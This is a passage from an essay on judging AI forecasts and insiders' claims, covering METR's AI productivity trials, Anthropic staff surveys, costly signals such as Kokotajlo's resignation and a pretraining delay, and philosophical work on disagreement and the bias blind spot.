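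A forecaster who relies too much on base rates should underestimate change whenever a trend breaks, in any field. A forecaster with good private reasons for a low estimate of risk should make that error less in the field they know. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were less accurate than the experts about AI but more accurate about climate technology, which changed little. Two fields are too few to show whether superforecasters rely too much on the past.

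### How access can mislead

Someone who uses AI all day has first-hand evidence of how much time it saves, but can still be badly wrong about it. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to work on real tasks from their own projects, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, but the developers believed AI had cut the time to 48 minutes. Experts whom METR asked to predict the result also expected AI to save time, so outsiders had the same bias.

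METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, but this time selection made the result unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger than it measured.

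Two surveys in 2026 asked people to estimate the gain for themselves. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with Claude Mythos Preview than with no AI at all. It reported the result in April as a geometric mean, which gives less weight to a few huge answers than an ordinary average does. These are the results, with 95% confidence intervals for the trials:

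| | Measured effect of AI | What people reported |
|---|---|---|
| First METR trial | 19% more time (2% to 39% more) | About 20% less time |
| Second trial, original developers | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) | Very large gains, in some cases |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) | Very large gains, in some cases |
| METR survey, median | None | 3 times the speed, 1.4 to 2 times the value |
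| Anthropic survey, mean | None | About 4 times the productivity |

The first trial shows that confident, experienced people can misjudge even the direction of an effect on their own work. It doesn't prove that Anthropic's staff were wrong, because AI improved a great deal in the year between the trial and the staff's estimates, and the staff were using a model that the developers in the trial never had.

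In the newest trial, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant used AI. They had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models, and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Newer models therefore bring real gains on at least one well-defined task. But the trial doesn't measure the gain over working without AI, which is what Anthropic asked its staff about.

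### Why people report more than they gain

METR suspects that people in surveys like Anthropic's estimate how long their present work would take without AI. That work includes things they would never have attempted by hand. A researcher who builds a data dashboard in one hour instead of ten has worked ten times as fast, but the dashboard may be of little value. METR examined the seven people in its own survey who gave at least two estimates of a tenfold or greater gain in value. It could find published work by only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

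People also remember where AI helped most. As METR (2026) points out, records of work with AI leave out the tasks that people do without it. If AI makes half of a day's work ten times as fast and doesn't help with the rest, the whole day's work goes only 1.8 times as fast. Other people's work may then hold things up, so a programmer can feel faster while the code waits for a colleague to review it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which used data from 718 firms, found that AI agents made coding more productive but reviews slower, so part of the gain never reached the firms' output.

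Anthropic had the same problem with specific claims. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some staff said it had made major research contributions by itself. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. The company acknowledged that it had checked only positive claims. As with the February survey, this check could lower the company's view of its model but not raise it.

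The meaning of "four times as productive" is also unclear. Redwood Research used arithmetic like Cotra's to calculate that if staff did everything four times as fast, algorithms would improve about 4^0.55, or 2.15, times as fast. With a third of AI progress coming from larger training runs, overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Redwood guessed that staff worked only about 1.55 times as fast, which by the same calculation speeds up progress by less than 20%.

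The staff probably exaggerated in April, but anyone who dismissed their answers for that reason would have been poorly prepared for October, when METR's assessment of Anthropic implied that progress there was about 1.7 times as fast because of AI. That is close to what a true fourfold gain would produce. Models had improved by then, so the staff may still have been wrong in April.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used surveys of Anthropic's staff in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, although they thought the staff probably overestimated their gains. Reported coding speed had risen from 1.25 to 4 times normal in seven months, so the gain above normal speed had grown from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. This rate would be right even if staff always exaggerated the gain by the same factor. However, the developers in METR's first trial reported a gain when they had actually worked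 more slowly, an error that exaggeration by a constant factor cannot explain.

Developers find out every day how long their work takes, yet in the trials they misjudged how AI affected their speed. Nobody gets such feedback about catastrophe, so long experience with AI models is a weaker reason to trust someone's estimate of danger than their estimate of speed.

### Statements that cost the speaker something

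The incentive criterion is one way to rule out commercial motives. It gives more weight to a statement if the speaker loses something by making it. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees believe that its work is very dangerous. If employees lose nothing by saying so and attract attention, 60 of the 100 might say it, along with 90 of the other 900, so only 40% of the speakers would be sincere. If saying so costs a year's salary, perhaps ten of the 100 and one of the 900 would speak, and 91% would be sincere. But these numbers would be the same whether or not the company's work was dangerous, so the criterion helps us judge what speakers believe but not whether they are right.

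Daniel Kokotajlo's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 is a clear case. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his wealth, as The New York Times reported that June. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' shares, but he didn't know that when he refused. He told the newspaper that he saw a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity.

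The refusal is strong evidence that Kokotajlo was seriously worried and not advertising OpenAI's products. It is much weaker evidence for the 70% figure, because someone who believed 10% might have refused too. He had also worked on AI risk before OpenAI hired him, so his sincerity doesn't show that he saw anything alarming there. Sincerity also doesn't show which forecast is right. In August 2026, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who work together on the same model, each estimated when the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to code. Lifland and colleagues report median dates of November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland.

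Statements about AI that require a personal sacrifice are also mostly warnings. Insiders who find the private evidence reassuring can simply stay at work, so we should expect this imbalance even if most insiders are calm.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A slowdown could reduce the value of the signatories' shares. But each of them risked much less than Kokotajlo, since a company can't easily punish so many people, and signing didn't require anyone to give anything up. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The letter shows that concern about the pace of development is common among employees. It is weak evidence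 of how high their risk estimates are, since someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% might well want such tools.

Anthropic appears to have given up more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted this. But smaller-scale research continued, and the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The cost in lost sales could be larger, because customers will also have to wait for the model. The delay is therefore some evidence that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say, but a much longer delay would be stronger evidence.

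Amodei also proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that large companies want rules because they can afford to follow them and smaller rivals can't. If the charge is right, large companies will support rules that burden others and avoid costly ones that bind themselves.

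The evidence for this charge is mixed. Amodei proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would mainly restrict leading companies such as his own, Anthropic. But he opposes a general pause, which would probably hurt Anthropic more. Even if the charge is correct, it doesn't show that the danger is small, because a company can also profit from fear of a real danger.

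### Evidence of bias must be independent

An accusation of bias is circular if it assumes the answer to the question in dispute. A sceptic would make this mistake by arguing that safety researchers must be biased because nobody sensible could put AI risk at 20%. So would a safety researcher who replied that the sceptic must be in denial because the danger is obvious.

The philosopher David Christensen (2011) proposed a rule against this in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*. You should not use your own reasoning about a disputed question to decide how far to trust someone else's opinion on it. Suppose two friends work out their equal shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Neither may conclude that the other is bad at arithmetic just because the answers differ. But if one says $450, which is more than the whole bill, the other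 can reject that answer without relying on their own calculation.

Some evidence about AI forecasters meets this standard. METR's first trial does, because the developers' own timings showed that they were wrong. So does the fact that far more experts than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup. Anyone can also check a forecaster's estimates for contradictions, such as a higher chance of extinction by 2036 than of a tenth of humanity dying by 2050. A financial motive is independent evidence too, but it shows only that someone had a reason to mislead, and people often don't act on such reasons.

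The rule becomes harder to apply when people disagree about many related questions. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Adam Elga (2007) gives the example of two friends who disagree about abortion and about nearly every moral and factual question connected with it. If they set those questions aside, they have almost nothing left to judge each other by. Worried and calm forecasters are in a similar position if they also disagree about what intelligence is, how technologies spread and how well governments respond to danger. Their records on questions with known answers are then the most useful evidence left.

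Nathan Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks when people can reasonably keep their own view by calling those who disagree biased. Showing that an opponent is biased isn't enough, because you may be just as biased. A sceptic who points out that safety researchers' jobs depend on people taking the risk seriously must also ask what they themselves would lose by changing their mind. If both sides have biases of unknown size, finding bias in the researchers gives the sceptic no clear reason to favour their own estimate.

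### Seeing bias only in other people

People are poor at making that comparison. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) asked people how much various biases affected them and others, such as the average American. People generally said they were less biased than others. This result alone proves little, because most people can rationally rate themselves better than average, as Benoît and Dubra showed with their example of drivers.

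Two further experiments provide stronger evidence. In the first, participants who had rated themselves above average read a description of how people overrate themselves, and still insisted that their ratings were accurate. In the second, participants took a test and judged it in ways that suited their results. They recognised this bias in a fellow participant but not in themselves.

Pronin's later work suggests that this happens because people look for their own bias by examining their thoughts, where they rarely find it, but judge other people's bias by their behaviour. An AI company employee may not remember thinking about the share price while forming a risk estimate, and a sceptic may not remember wishing for a comforting answer. Both could still be biased, even if they remember correctly.

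Learning how wrong other people have been may correct bias better than introspection does. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains from AI than any other group in the 2026 survey. METR leans towards thinking that this knowledge made their answers more accurate, but it admits that they may have overcorrected or may do work in which AI helps less. Only another measured trial could show which explanation is right.
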